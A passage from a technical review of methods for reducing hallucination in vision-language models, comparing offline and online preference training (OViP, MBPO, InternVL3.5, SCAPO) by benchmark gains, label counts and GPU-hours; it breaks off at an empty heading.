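To summarize the results, Liu and colleagues created the Hallucination Reduction Index. It adds up the gains on five measures: the two F1 scores, the MMHal-Bench score, LLaVA-Bench and the F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions. If *a_i* is a model's result on measure *i*, the index is

$$\mathrm{HRI}=2\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{a_i-a_i^{\mathrm{base}}}{a_i^{\mathrm{ref}}-a_i^{\mathrm{base}}}.$$

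The base values come from the untrained model. For the main 7B results, the reference values come from OViP after two epochs, so OViP scores 10 at that point and the other models' scores reflect their gains relative to OViP's. HALVA scores 9.1, GRPO 6.8, mDPO 3.0, DPO 1.7, RLAIF-V 1.4, iterative DPO 1.3 and OPA-DPO −5.6. OViP scores 9.6 after one epoch.

The index gives more weight to measures on which OViP improved little. OViP gained only 1.78 points of F1 on Object HalBench, so each point there is worth 1.12 on the index, about twice as much as a point on LLaVA-Bench. OPA-DPO's total is negative mainly because it loses 10.3 index points on Object HalBench. It gains 4.7 on the other four measures together, and it has the highest MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench scores of all the 7B models.

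After one epoch, OViP leads GRPO by 2.8 index points, and 2.4 of those points come from LLaVA-Bench, a 60-question test on which OViP scores 4.4 points higher. OViP's score on that test fell by 2.2 points in its second epoch. When both methods are trained for two epochs, OViP leads by 3.3 index points, and the lead is spread more evenly over the five measures.

The reference values also change between experiments. In the loss ablation, they are the best result on each benchmark, and the OViP model that scores 9.6 in the main results would score 7.6 under them. At 13B, two epochs of OViP improved F1 on Object HalBench by only 0.02 points, which would have made the formula useless, so Liu and colleagues chose a reference value of 79.0 instead. Index values from the loss ablation or the 13B results are therefore not comparable with the 7B figures above.

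### How much of the difference is chance

Liu and colleagues do not report repeated runs, but their loss ablation may include an unintended one. It compares the OViP loss with a simpler version that omits the terms without an image. At the published settings those terms cancel, so the two losses are mathematically identical. If the ablation used the same settings, the difference between the two rows' scores is due only to chance.

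When trained from LLaVA-1.5, the two versions differed by 0.18 on MMHal-Bench and 0.3 on AMBER's F1. In a second pair of runs, starting from a model already trained with DPO, they differed by 0.12 on MMHal-Bench and 0.7 on Object HalBench's F1. Judged by these differences, GRPO and one epoch of OViP are level on MMHal-Bench and both F1 scores. The gap of 1.8 in AMBER's F1 between OViP and offline DPO is much too large to explain this way.

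In the same ablation, the image pairs seem to matter a good deal. The model wrote all its answers just before training in these runs. Training with only the text loss lowered F1 on AMBER from 65.0 to 63.6. Adding the image loss brought it to 65.4, and the image loss alone gave 66.6 but a lower MMHal-Bench score (2.12 against 2.35). GRPO had no image pairs, so OViP's lead over it is not evidence that the DPO loss is a better update rule than GRPO's.

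The need to generate the images is less clear. OViP scored 10.9 on the index with images generated during training, 9.8 with random crops and 9.2 with images generated in advance. It scored 9.6 and 10.0 in the main 7B results, which use the same reference values, so its lead of 1.1 over random crops could be chance. The anchor loss from mDPO did harm in every combination Liu and colleagues tried, although it had helped mDPO and OPA-DPO.

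### The same loss with stored and fresh answers

In the comparison that best isolates online sampling, Liu and colleagues trained the model on its own answers in both the offline and online versions. They sampled and filtered those answers before training in the offline version and throughout training in the online version. They ran each version for one epoch with the ordinary DPO loss and, separately, for one epoch with the OViP loss.

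Online training scored at least four points higher on the index with either loss. The index uses the same reference values here as in the main results, so the scores can be compared, and four points is 40% of OViP's total gain over two epochs. Liu and colleagues report that online training did better on every benchmark. Online training kept AMBER coverage above 50% even with the ordinary DPO loss, which suggests that OViP's image pairs are not the only reason its descriptions stay informative.

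This is stronger evidence for online sampling than Apple's BDHS test, which kept the preferred answers fixed. Here, one version normally takes both answers in a pair from the starting model, and the other takes both from the current model.

The size of the effect on hallucination is hard to judge because the first version of the paper refers readers to an appendix for the results on each benchmark, but they are not there. A four-point difference in the index could come mostly from fewer false objects, better coverage or higher LLaVA-Bench scores.

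Online sampling also takes more compute. OViP's training took about 17 hours on seven A800 GPUs, or about 119 GPU-hours. Four GPUs trained the model, one ran the scorer and two generated images. Apart from the weight updates and related computation, sampling the 16 answers took the most time, followed by generating the images. Liu and colleagues describe OViP as exceptionally efficient because one epoch of it beat two epochs of GRPO. That comparison leaves out the compute used per epoch, which for OViP includes running an image generator that GRPO doesn't need. The first version of the paper doesn't give GRPO's settings, or training times for GRPO and the offline methods.

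### What happens in a second epoch

Liu and colleagues also tested checkpoints of their 7B models from several points over two epochs. The index fell in the second epoch for every method that was not fully online, most of all for training on the existing dataset. The online methods kept improving.

Liu and colleagues call the decline overfitting. In a second offline epoch, the model trains on the same answers again, and the DPO loss still favors widening the likelihood gap between the two answers in each pair. Online training reuses the prompts in the second epoch but samples new answers, so mistakes that the model no longer makes drop out of the pairs.

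The index can fall even if false objects have not returned. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier methods such as OPA-DPO, which trained for several rounds on small, fixed datasets, reported large gains on CHAIR, which they regard as a sign of the same overfitting. A developer who monitors only the hallucination rate could therefore see steady progress while the descriptions become less complete.

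OViP's second epoch also had a drawback at 7B. It raised coverage by half a point and the MMHal-Bench score by 0.13, and left CHAIR at 4.0%, but combined accuracy on four tests of general visual ability fell from 0.9 points above its level at the start of training to 1.0 point below it. At 13B, the combined gain grew from 0.9 to 2.0 points. GRPO lost 3.8 points on these tests at 7B, the same as offline DPO, so sampling answers online does not by itself protect a model's other abilities.

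Online DPO's index also dropped early in training before it rose, as did that of DPO on answers sampled once from the starting model. GRPO and OViP did not drop, but improved slowly at first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting model concentrates its probability on a few answers, so at first it forgets more than it learns. As the distribution widens, new samples become more varied and the pairs more informative, a benefit that DPO on answers sampled only once does not get.

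The measurements fit part of this account. The average probability (geometric mean) of a token in the model's own answers was 41% before training, 38% after offline DPO and 34% after online DPO, so online training did spread the probability more widely. However, the starting model already wrote about 14 different answers in 16 attempts at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The number rose to about 15 within ten steps and barely changed after that, so a lack of variety in the samples is a doubtful explanation for the dip. Whatever caused the dip, a developer who stopped an online DPO run early could wrongly conclude that the method does not work.

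## Offline training combined with online training: MBPO and InternVL3.5

OViP's online training kept descriptions fuller than offline training did, but it had to sample and score 16 answers per prompt, whereas reusing stored pairs takes little compute. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024), a theoretical paper on language models, argues for combining offline and online training, because offline training is limited by what the reference model and the stored answers contain, while purely online training doesn't use stored answers that could narrow its search. Apple's mixed DPO had already combined stored and fresh pairs in one run. In 2025, MBPO combined stored pairs with fresh answers to questions that a program can grade, and InternVL3.5 ran an offline stage followed by an online one.

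### MBPO: two kinds of data in one loss

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, designed MBPO for models that rely too much on language habits and too little on the image. (They are not the team behind OViP.)

For the offline half, they took 60,000 open-ended examples from MMSeed-163K, an instruction dataset. They then measured how much the image *m* raises the probability of the dataset's answer *y* to a question *q*, compared with a blank image *m*₀:

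$$\mathrm{IIG}=\log\pi(y\mid m,q)-\log\pi(y\mid m_0,q).$$

An answer that the model could guess from the question alone has an image information gain (IIG) near zero. The team kept the 10,000 examples with the highest IIG and used their answers as the preferred ones.

To get a rejected answer, MBPO changed the image's pixels in 20 small steps, each in the direction that made the preferred answer less likely, and had the model answer from the altered image. In one example, Qwen2-VL described a dog sticking its head out of a car window as a dog riding in a stroller. With random noise instead, the model still described a dog in a car, which would make a poor rejected answer. As with the hints in RPO, these answers are on-policy only for the altered input.

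The online half consists of about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions from the same dataset. The policy generates 16 answers to each, and a program compares the chosen letter or word with the answer key. A correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 0, the same scores given to the preferred and rejected answers in the stored pairs.

MBPO trains on both halves with GRPO. With *c*(ρ, *A*) as PPO's clipped term, training maximizes

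$$J=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{off}}}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}c(\rho_{ij},\hat A_{ij})+\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{on}}}\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}c(\rho_{ij},\hat A_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right),$$

where a batch of *B* prompts contains *N*_off stored pairs and *N*_on questions, *G* is 16 and β is 0.1. Because the loss averages over the answers to each prompt, a stored pair counts as much as a question with 16 answers. There are about five times as many pairs as questions.

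A stored pair is a group of two with a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so its advantages are always +1 and −1. When the policy answers a question correctly in 12 of 16 attempts, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong answer has −1.73.

Unlike DPO, MBPO does not reduce a pair's weight as the model learns to rank it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues' text model degenerated without this weighting. MBPO's KL penalty and low learning rate presumably prevent this, and training lasted only about three hours on four H100 GPUs.

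### What each half contributed

Liu and colleagues trained two 7B models on each half separately and on both halves together. In the table, "Object" is the response rate on Object HalBench, and "MMHal" is the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Object, Qwen2-VL | MMHal, Qwen2-VL | Object, Qwen2.5-VL | MMHal, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 34% | 14.1% | 42% |
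| Offline, random noise | 10.2% | 36% | 12.4% | 38% |
| Offline, adversarial noise | 7.8% | 33% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Online only | 8.5% | 35% | 9.1% | 36% |
| Both halves (MBPO) | 7.5% | 35% | 6.4% | 33% |

On Object HalBench, offline or online training alone achieved most of the reduction. Adding online training to offline training lowered the hallucination rate by a further 0.3 percentage points for Qwen2-VL and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-VL, or about one and three descriptions out of 300. On MMHal-Bench, MBPO did not improve Qwen2-VL's results, but it removed hallucinations from about nine of Qwen2.5-VL's 96 answers.

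The method of altering the image mattered more than combining offline and online training. Random noise barely helped. When the team used a weaker attack that adjusted the pixels five times instead of 20, offline training alone lowered Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 4.5%, compared with 7.5% for the full method. The same run raised the rate on MMHal-Bench from 34% to 40%, so it was not better overall. The team did not test the weaker attack together with online training.

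MBPO achieved a lower hallucination rate on Object HalBench than training on older preference data, which left Qwen2.5-VL at 10.5% with POVID's pairs and 11.8% with RLAIF-V's. Both sets of pairs came from other models. But the evaluation does not measure coverage, so some of the improvement could come from shorter or vaguer descriptions. The ablation also cannot show whether fresh answers are better than stored ones, because the online half uses different questions too.

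### InternVL3.5: offline first, then online

InternVL3.5 is a family of open vision-language models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the models with a two-stage method they call Cascade RL.

The offline stage uses mixed preference optimization (MPO) on about 200,000 answer pairs. MPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. One trains the model to judge whether each answer is good or bad on its own, and the other trains it to imitate the good answers.

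The online stage uses GSPO, a relative of GRPO, on about 70,000 questions. GSPO computes advantages as GRPO does, but clips one probability ratio for the whole answer:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

The exponent, one over the number of tokens, makes *s* the geometric mean of the per-token probability ratios. If every token of a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the answer becomes about 21,000 times more likely, but *s* is only 1.01. The team left out the KL penalty.

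For the online stage, Wang and colleagues reused offline questions whose stored answers were right 20% to 80% of the time, and added questions from newer datasets. Questions in that range are likely to produce both right and wrong answers, which a group-based method needs.

The InternVL3.5 paper gives three reasons for putting the offline stage first. The offline stage samples its answers before training, so the policy cannot learn to exploit the reward as it goes. It also takes little compute, because several models can learn from the same stored answers. Finally, the paper reports that stronger models train more stably online, so a model already improved offline is a better starting point.

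They measured the cost of each option on the 8B model. The score is an average over seven tests of reasoning.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU-hours | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 53.6 |
| Offline (MPO) | about 300 | 56.3 |
| Online (GSPO), one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| Online (GSPO), two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| Offline, then online | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

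The offline stage gained 2.7 points with about 5% of the compute that online training used to gain 3.7. Its 300 hours probably exclude the compute used to sample the stored answers. The combination beat two passes of online training with about half the compute, which is a strong practical argument for it.

The evidence that offline training prepares the model for online training is weaker. One online pass added 4.0 points after the offline stage and 3.7 without it, so the gains from the two stages are roughly additive. The team did not test reversing or mixing the stages. The stages' relative contributions also varied with model size. At 2B, the offline stage added 2.6 points and the online stage 9.6, compared with 2.0 and 4.5 at 241B.

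### These are reasoning scores

All seven tests in that comparison concern mathematics, logic or academic subjects. Wang and colleagues measured hallucination only on the finished models, so their results do not show whether either training stage reduced it. Their three hallucination tests are POPE, CRPE (relations between objects) and HallusionBench (misleading images and questions), none of which scores a free-form description of an image.

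InternVL3.5-8B scored higher than its InternVL3 predecessor on HallusionBench (54.5 versus 49.9) but lower on POPE (88.7 versus 91.1). POPE scores fell at all five sizes that the two generations share. Other parts of the training also changed, and POPE's answer key is unreliable, so these declines are not evidence that Cascade RL causes hallucination. Still, a ten-point gain in reasoning does not necessarily improve recognition of which objects are present. The team suspects that its focus on text and reasoning slightly hurt general image understanding.

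A model can answer incorrectly because it misread a graph or because it made an arithmetic mistake, so a loss of accuracy does not necessarily indicate hallucination. Yet according to *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026), studies of reasoning models often treat it as a sign of hallucination.

### What a correct answer proves

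Questions with a known answer suit online training because the reward stays reliable as the policy changes. A program that compares letters gives no extra reward for long answers or confident wording, and it takes almost no compute to run on 16 answers per question. MBPO keeps the KL penalty that many reasoning projects drop. So does *DEEPO* (2026), which trains with GRPO on questions about images and videos and sets the penalty's coefficient to 0.04.

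But a correct answer does not prove that the model used the image. A model that always says yes when asked whether there is a fork beside a plate will often be right, and the reward will make it more likely to keep answering that way. In *Staying VIGILant*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to training on final answers. Their offline method, VIGIL, adds to DPO a loss much like mDPO's image loss. It blocks the connections through which the text part of the model reads the image, rather than cropping the image, and trains the model to make the preferred answer less likely when they are blocked.

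For comparison with VIGIL, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO. The GRPO model scored lower than VIGIL on POPE's hardest questions (84.1 against 86.9), even though its reward was accuracy on POPE. It also scored lower on MMHal-Bench (37.5 against 40.2), but slightly higher on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning (50.1 against 49.5). The methods also differ in their data and loss, so these results do not show that online training is worse in general.

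### GRPO on free descriptions

A free-form description has no answer key, so researchers have to judge it with a model or against a list of what the image contains. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such a list, called DOPA, for 5,000 COCO photographs. It records whether each of 160 kinds of object is present in each image. Qwen3.6-27B, an open vision-language model, made these 800,000 judgements. People then checked 30 random images for each kind of object, and the team revised its instructions to the model until a fresh sample contained no errors. This check is fairly loose, because a kind of object with 5% of its entries wrong would pass about one time in five.

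Once the list exists, the program can score any number of descriptions by looking up the objects they mention. In effect, this turns part of a free description into a series of checkable questions. The program does not check attributes, positions or actions.

Long and colleagues compared offline and online methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The offline methods learned from pairs of the model's own stored answers, labeled by Qwen3.6-27B. The online methods learned from DOPA. The caption score uses the same formula as OViP's F1. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO that weight long answers differently.

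| Training | Caption score, AMBER | Caption score, COCO | Yes/no accuracy, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9% |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8% |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9% |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8% |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 83.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 84.1% |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4% |

GRPO and its two variants made captions worse by this measure, while ordinary DPO improved them slightly. The models hallucinated less by stating fewer facts. When asked for detail, the original model stated about 42 separate facts per answer, the GRPO model 32 and the DAPO model 24. Even if the GRPO model had made no errors on AMBER, its caption score would imply coverage of about 54%, down from 64%.

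This contradicts OViP, where GRPO raised coverage, probably because the scorer favored completeness. Long and colleagues show that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of reward. Penalizing a whole answer for its hallucination rate lowered that rate to 4%, but coverage collapsed. When they instead rewarded a whole answer for its caption score, coverage rose, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 17%. Sampling answers online evidently does not protect coverage by itself.

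### Credit for each part of a sentence

SCAPO, the team's own method, splits each answer into short segments and rewards each one separately. For a segment that mentions *n*_new correct objects for the first time, repeats *n*_rep correct objects and invents *n*_hal objects, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}-r_h\,\lambda_h(n_{\mathrm{hal}})&\text{if }n_{\mathrm{hal}}>0\\-r_{\mathrm{reg}}&\text{if it mentions no objects}\\r_g\,\lambda_g(n_{\mathrm{new}})+r_{\mathrm{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_{\mathrm{rep}})&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

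The coefficients are fixed, and the functions λ increase with the number of objects. SCAPO uses the reward directly as the advantage for every token in the segment, so it needs no value model or comparison within a group. It keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

Suppose the model writes, "A woman is holding a red umbrella, two dogs are walking beside her, and a car is parked behind them," but the image contains no car. GRPO gives the whole sentence one advantage. SCAPO rewards the segments about the woman and the dogs and penalizes only the one about the car. If the umbrella is blue, though, SCAPO still rewards "red", because DOPA covers only objects.

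SCAPO's gain comes mostly from mentioning more objects. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of mentioned objects that were false barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. But hallucination fell on other tests, for example from 39.6% to 33.3% of answers on MMHal-Bench. Label density also matters, since SCAPO's coverage on AMBER reached only 66.1% with COCO's own annotations in place of DOPA.

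The comparison does not show whether online training is better than offline training, because the two groups used different labels. SCAPO's lead over GRPO is more informative because both learned from DOPA. RLHF-V's corrections had already provided evidence for marking individual errors in offline training, and SCAPO's lead adds to that evidence.

### Do gains on yes/no questions carry over to captions?

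MBPO's online half provides the best evidence that training on questions can reduce hallucination in descriptions. It included no descriptions, yet it lowered the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 14.1% to 9.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 10.9% to 8.5% for Qwen2-VL. Learning to answer questions about an image may well improve how a model uses images in general. But some of the questions came with instructions to reply with just a letter, and practice at short replies could also have lowered the rate by making descriptions shorter. Without coverage or length figures, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

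Long and colleagues found that captioning can also improve while yes/no accuracy gets worse, and vice versa. DPO improved captions but lowered yes/no accuracy on AMBER by 12 points, while OPA-DPO raised yes/no accuracy but made captions less complete. Developers who want reliable descriptions therefore can't use a yes/no test to choose between methods.

Transfer from captions to yes/no questions looks modest as well. The SCAPO-trained model reached 87.4% accuracy when it described the image before answering. The untrained model reached 86.9% the same way and 83.9% when it answered directly, so training contributed only 0.5 points of the 3.5-point gain.

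## Hallucination reduced per label and per GPU-hour

InternVL3.5 compares the GPU-hours used by offline and online training, but measures the benefit on reasoning tests. Studies of hallucination rarely report the labels and compute they used in a comparable form, so the published figures support only rough ratios. These ratios depend heavily on which labels and GPU-hours one counts.

### Points removed per thousand items

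One simple measure of label efficiency is the drop in AMBER's hallucination rate per thousand training items. If the rate is *h*₀ before training and *h*₁ after training on *n* thousand items,

$$E=\frac{h_0-h_1}{n}.$$

The 2025 retest by Yang and colleagues lists hallucination rates and data sizes for several methods applied to LLaVA-1.5 7B, which started at a rate of 34.7%. OPA-DPO removed 23.1 percentage points from that rate with 4,800 items, or 4.8 points per thousand items. RLAIF-V removed 18.5 points with 16,000 items, or 1.2 per thousand. The table also includes HA-DPO, a 2023 method in which GPT-4 corrects the model's answers. A negative number of points removed means the hallucination rate was higher than LLaVA-1.5's.

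| Method | Items | Points removed | Points per 1,000 items | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 23.1 | 4.8 | −3.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 18.5 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| mDPO | 10,000 | 10.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| HALVA | 21,500 | 2.5 | 0.1 | +1.4 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
| HA-DPO | 6,000 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, size as listed | 122,000 | −11.9 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
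| LLaVA-RLHF, human comparisons | 10,000 | −11.9 | −1.2 | +1.6 |

Yang and colleagues took the mDPO and HALVA figures from other papers and tested the other models themselves. With 1,004 images, a rate near 35% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so the measured effects of POVID and HA-DPO are indistinguishable from zero.

LLaVA-RLHF is the only fully online method in the table, and its ratio is meaningless because the 11.9-point deficit is relative to a model it did not start from. The ratio is also twelve times worse per item if we count its 10,000 human comparisons instead of the 122,000 supervised examples. The table therefore supports comparisons among offline and iterative methods, but not between those methods and online training.

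### Why small datasets look efficient

Hallucination started at 34.7 points, so no method could remove more than that. Even if RLAIF-V had eliminated hallucination altogether, its 16,000 items would have limited it to 2.2 points per thousand items, below OPA-DPO's 4.8.

Returns also diminish well before that limit. Yang and colleagues trained on 2,400 items as well as on the full 4,800, so one can estimate what the second half of the data added. These are the points removed per thousand items:

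| Training | First 2,400 items | Next 2,400 items |
|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO, 7B | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| DPO without prior fine-tuning, 7B | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| OPA-DPO, 13B | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| DPO without prior fine-tuning, 13B | 2.6 | −0.8 |

OPA-DPO's second 2,400 items lowered the 7B model's hallucination rate by 1.5 points per thousand items, not far above RLAIF-V's average over 16,000 items. Much of OPA-DPO's apparent fourfold advantage could therefore come from stopping after fewer items. The figure for the 13B model is negative because doubling the data raised the hallucination rate by 1.9 points, probably by chance.

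It would be fairer to compare how many items each method needs to reach the same hallucination rate. OPA-DPO still does well by that standard, since it reached 15.1% with 2,400 items, while RLAIF-V reached 16.2% with 16,000. However, OPA-DPO's descriptions covered fewer of the objects (47.8% against 50.4%).

### What counts as one label

An item in OPA-DPO contains much more than one preference. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4V received a four-sentence description of a living room and returned four ratings, two corrected sentences, an additional sentence and its own description of the whole image. The item also includes RLAIF-V's preferred answer, which an open model had already checked claim by claim. If GPT-4V's rewrite and the preferred answer count as two labels, OPA-DPO's ratio falls from 4.8 to 2.4.

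Amirloo and colleagues distinguish datasets that rank existing answers from those that construct a new one. A constructed answer can carry more information than a ranking, and the 13B results in the retest fit this. RLHF-V's 1,400 human corrections reduced hallucination by 6.7 points, or 4.8 points per thousand labels, compared with 4.0 for OPA-DPO. But Yang and colleagues took the RLHF-V figures from another paper and listed them under LLaVA-1.5 13B, whereas the original RLHF-V started from Muffin, so the 6.7-point reduction may be calculated from the wrong baseline.

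The reduction per label can depend on what is counted as a label, even within one experiment. In their 2025 study of filtered pairs, Yu and colleagues lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's AMBER hallucination rate by 21.1 points. They trained on about 6,400 pairs, so the rate fell by 3.3 points per thousand pairs. The classifier that selected the answers was trained on 8,400 labels from DeepSeek-V3, and counting those instead gives 2.5 points per thousand labels. If the classifier judged five answers to each of the 7,600 prompts, it made about 38,000 judgements, which gives 0.6 points per thousand judgements. None of these counts includes the reference answers that the classifier also used.

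The starting models differ too. Silkie, a version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained on VLFeedback's 80,000 items, had an AMBER hallucination rate only two points below the original model's, or 0.03 points per thousand items. LLaVA-1.5 might have improved by a different amount with the same data. Published results for the same method also vary. Yu and colleagues list POVID's hallucination rate as 28.6%, while Yang and colleagues measured 34.3%. Using the lower figure would raise POVID's ratio from 0.02 to 0.36.

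### What each method computes

GPU-hours depend mainly on how many answers a method generates and how many networks process each one. The table lists the work for one visit to one prompt, where *k* is the number of answers in a group. A training pass runs one answer through a network and updates its weights.

| Method | Models in use | Answers generated | Judgements | Training passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
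| DPO | Policy, reference | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Iterative DPO | Policy, reference; a judge between rounds | *k* per round | Up to *k* per round | 2 for each pair |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference, judge | 2 | 1 comparison | 2 |
| GRPO | Policy, reference, scorer | *k* | *k* | *k* |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value model | 1 | 1 | 1 for the policy, 1 for the value model |

These counts can overstate the memory needed. With LoRA, the policy and the reference model share frozen weights, and switching off the trained correction recovers the reference model. In DPO, a developer can also compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and remove that model from memory. Online methods can't do this because they generate new answers during training. GRPO needs no scoring model if a program can check the answers, and no reference model if the developer drops the KL penalty.

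A larger judge also uses more compute. Apple's judge for online DPO had 34 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the policy. Processing two answers with a model of that size takes about as much arithmetic as the rest of the training step, including generating the answers.

### LLaVA-RLHF beside a small DPO run

LLaVA-RLHF made four passes over 72,000 prompts, or 288,000 rollouts, while its number of PPO steps implies 256,000. The calculation below uses the higher figure. Sun and colleagues describe two epochs of gradient steps per batch, so each answer probably went through two training passes in both the policy and the value model.

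Compare this with ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs, also for four passes:

| Work, counted in answers | DPO on 5,000 pairs | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 0 | 288,000 |
| Reward-model scores | 0 | 288,000 |
| Value-model predictions | 0 | 288,000 |
| Reference-model evaluations | 40,000 | 288,000 |
| Policy training passes | 40,000 | 576,000 |
| Value-model training passes | 0 | 576,000 |

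We can add these up by defining one unit as the arithmetic needed to run one answer through a 7B model without training. A training pass with LoRA takes about two units, because it also runs backward through the network but does not update the frozen weights. Each pass takes 13/7 as much compute in a 13B model, the size of LLaVA-RLHF's reward and value models. If all answers are equally long, the DPO run takes 120,000 units and training LLaVA-RLHF's 7B policy takes about 4.9 million, or 41 times as many.

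PPO's extra arithmetic per answer explains only part of that difference. LLaVA-RLHF processed 7.2 times as many answers as the DPO run, counting repeated visits to the same stored answer, and did 5.7 times as much arithmetic on each. The value model accounts for more than half of LLaVA-RLHF's total, so GRPO and RLOO save substantial compute by removing it, at least when the value model is larger than the policy.

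OPA-DPO's loss evaluates three answers with the original image and two with a partly masked one, so processing an item once takes two and a half times as much compute as processing an ordinary pair. Including the fine-tuning stage but not the GPT-4V calls, its 7B run takes about 330,000 units, nearly three times as many as the small DPO run and a fifteenth as many as LLaVA-RLHF.

These units convert roughly to GPU-hours if we assume that the image, prompt and answer together take 600 tokens and that an A100 sustains 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of its peak. The DPO run would then take about 3 GPU-hours and LLaVA-RLHF about 115. LLaVA-RLHF's actual figure was probably considerably higher, because its training includes generating text one token at a time, which uses a GPU much less efficiently.

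### The GPU-hours that researchers report

Published figures cover different parts of the work:

| Training run and hardware | GPU-hours | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| POVID, one A100 | About 6 | Training, without the GPT-4V calls |
| RLHF-V, eight A100s | Under 8 | Training, without the annotators' work |
| MBPO, four H100s | About 12 | Training |
| OViP, seven A800s | About 119 | Sampling, scoring, image generation and training |
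| RLAIF-V, eight A100s | 432 | 384 for data collection, 48 for DPO |
| InternVL3.5 8B, offline stage | About 300 | Training for reasoning |
| InternVL3.5 8B, one online pass | About 5,500 | Training for reasoning |
| LLaVA-RLHF, eight A100s | Not stated | |
| OPA-DPO | Not stated | |
| Filtered pairs (Yu and colleagues, 2025) | Not stated | |
| Apple's DPO, PPO and RLOO runs | Not stated | |

An H100 does much more computation per hour than an A100. The A800 is a version of the A100 with slower connections between GPUs, so OViP's GPU-hours and RLAIF-V's are roughly comparable. The reported figures include no GPU-hour total for a PPO run aimed at hallucination.

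OViP and RLAIF-V can be roughly compared because Liu and colleagues evaluated both on LLaVA-1.5 7B. On AMBER, OViP lowered the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image by 3.1 percentage points, and the published RLAIF-V model lowered it by 4.0. If OViP's 119 GPU-hours refer to one epoch of the 7B model, its reduction was 2.6 points per 100 GPU-hours. RLAIF-V's reduction was 0.9 points per 100 GPU-hours, including the time for data collection.

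The order reverses for a developer who already has RLAIF-V's pairs. DPO took 48 GPU-hours and removed 8.3 points per 100 GPU-hours, three times OViP's figure. This somewhat overstates RLAIF-V's efficiency, because its later rounds depended on pairs sampled from the model as it improved. Still, other developers can download stored answers and labels, whereas they have to generate fresh answers for every new model they train online.

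OViP's 119 GPU-hours also include work that online training does not require. Training the model and sampling its answers took 68 GPU-hours, scoring took 17 and image generation took 34. Replacing the generated images with random crops would have freed two GPUs with little apparent loss of quality. Some of the remaining time was spent waiting, because a process that needed extra samples to fill its batch could delay the others.

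### Getting more use from each label

DPO can reuse a human comparison only by training on the same two answers again, whereas a reward model trained on that comparison can score answers that no person has seen. LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 comparisons to train a reward model that scored up to 288,000 rollouts, about 29 per comparison. At 30 cents per comparison, paying people to compare those rollouts in pairs would have cost about $43,000 instead of $3,000.

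Labels can also be reused without online training. Yu and colleagues used their classifier between rounds of DPO. They trained it only on answers from the 7B model but also used it to select training pairs for LLaVA-1.5 13B, whose AMBER hallucination rate fell from 31.8% to 12.8%. On held-out answers, the classifier's labels matched DeepSeek-V3's 90% of the time.

The paper concludes from the comparison with LLaVA-RLHF that classifying answers works better than scoring them with a reward model. The evidence is weak, because the two projects also differ in starting model, labels and training algorithm. The classifier's access to a reference answer may matter more than its yes/no output.

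Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the price of labels. Suppose an online method needs *n*_on labels and *h*_on GPU-hours to reach a given hallucination rate, and an offline method needs *n*_off and *h*_off. With a price of *c* per label and *g* per GPU-hour, online training is cheaper when

$$c\,(n_{\mathrm{off}}-n_{\mathrm{on}})>g\,(h_{\mathrm{on}}-h_{\mathrm{off}}).$$

At 30 cents per human comparison and an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, an online run that takes 100 extra GPU-hours has to save at least 667 comparisons to pay for itself. That is not many, so online training could easily break even if its reward model is good.

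Extra GPU-hours are harder to justify when the labels come from an open model. RLAIF-V's data collection took 384 GPU-hours for 16,000 items, or 86 seconds per item. At the same assumed price, that is about 5 cents per item, including the time to generate the answers. Each of the 100 extra GPU-hours would then have to save about 42 items instead of seven comparisons.

Online reuse therefore makes most sense when prompts are plentiful, human labels are scarce, and the judge is reliable even on answers unlike those it was trained on. The last condition matters most because extra rollouts reinforce the judge's systematic errors, as probably happened with the POVID reward model in Apple's study.

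### A matched experiment

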